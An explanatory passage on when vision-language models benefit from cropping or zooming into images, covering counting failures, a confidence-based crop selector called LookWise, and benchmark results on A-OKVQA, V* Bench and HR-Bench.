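When a model has to count objects, cropping for more detail can leave some of them out. Zhan and colleagues showed Qwen3.8-Flash-Next strips containing 6 to 20 objects spread across ten token positions. The model counted almost perfectly when there were fewer than ten objects, got 26.7% right with exactly ten, and failed every time with more. A simple classifier trained on the encoder's output recovered all the counts, so the information had reached the visual tokens. A crop could help by spreading the objects over more tokens, provided it includes every object.

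The effect of zooming on counting varies between models. On CountQA, a counting benchmark, the VISTA procedure lowered Qwen3.8's score from 77.3% to 74.1% but raised the scores of the other three models by 1 to 4 points. Adding both *ResVision* remedies, the full image and the resizing, did not recover the loss and left Qwen3.8 at 73.5%.

### Deciding whether to crop

The software can avoid some errors by cropping only when the model seems to need it. LookWise first asks the model to answer from the full image and calculates its confidence,

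C = (1/T) × Σ P(yₜ),

where T is the number of tokens in the answer and P(yₜ) is the probability the model gave to token t. If the model gives the two tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.95 and 0.65, C is 0.80. With a threshold of 0.73, the software accepts the answer. With a threshold of 0.96, it looks for a crop.

To place the crop, the model names the objects in the question and is then prompted to locate each one. The software measures which parts of the image the model attends to, tries windows of several sizes, and keeps the one that stands out most from its surroundings. The model then answers again from the full image and the crop.

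Shen and colleagues use the "SLOW DOWN" sign to illustrate how a crop can do harm, but they do not count how often cropping turns right answers wrong. On A-OKVQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs that also require general knowledge, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 71.4% with no crops, 72.0% with a crop for every question, and 73.1% when LookWise skipped the crop for the 67.6% of questions with the most confident answers. The gap between the last two scores implies that cropping turned right answers wrong on at least 1.1% of the questions.

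The 1.1-point difference between the last two scores must come from the skipped questions. Cropping on these would have changed the answer from right to wrong for at least 1.1% of all the questions in the set. The actual share could be much higher, because any wrong answers that the crops corrected would offset some of the losses. On V* Bench, the same comparison gives 85.9% and 86.4%, a difference of one question.

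The measured benefit on A-OKVQA is also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tuned the threshold on that benchmark. With a fixed threshold of 0.96, the score was 72.2%, only about a quarter of a point above cropping every time. The time saving on A-OKVQA was clearer, as the tuned threshold cut the total from 26 minutes to 13. On V* Bench, however, it increased the total from 64 minutes to 78, because the model answered every question once and then still needed a crop for 77% of them.

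Results from VisLens suggest that unnecessary crops do little harm on average if the model keeps the full image. He et al. left VisLens switched on for three sets of questions about ordinary photographs, including A-OKVQA. In nine comparisons across three models, the score rose five times, fell three times and stayed the same once, and no change was larger than one point.

Choosing when to crop matters more for methods that replace the image. Retrieval-Augmented Perception made LLaVA-1.5 less accurate on everyday photographs, which is one reason to use a selector such as ViRGo.

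Skipping crops can also lower accuracy on large images. On HR-Bench 8K, LookWise scored 70.0% when it cropped for every question but 68.3% when it used a confidence threshold of 0.80 to decide whether to crop. A model can be confident in a wrong answer when shrinking the image has removed the detail it needs, so it may skip a crop that would have helped.
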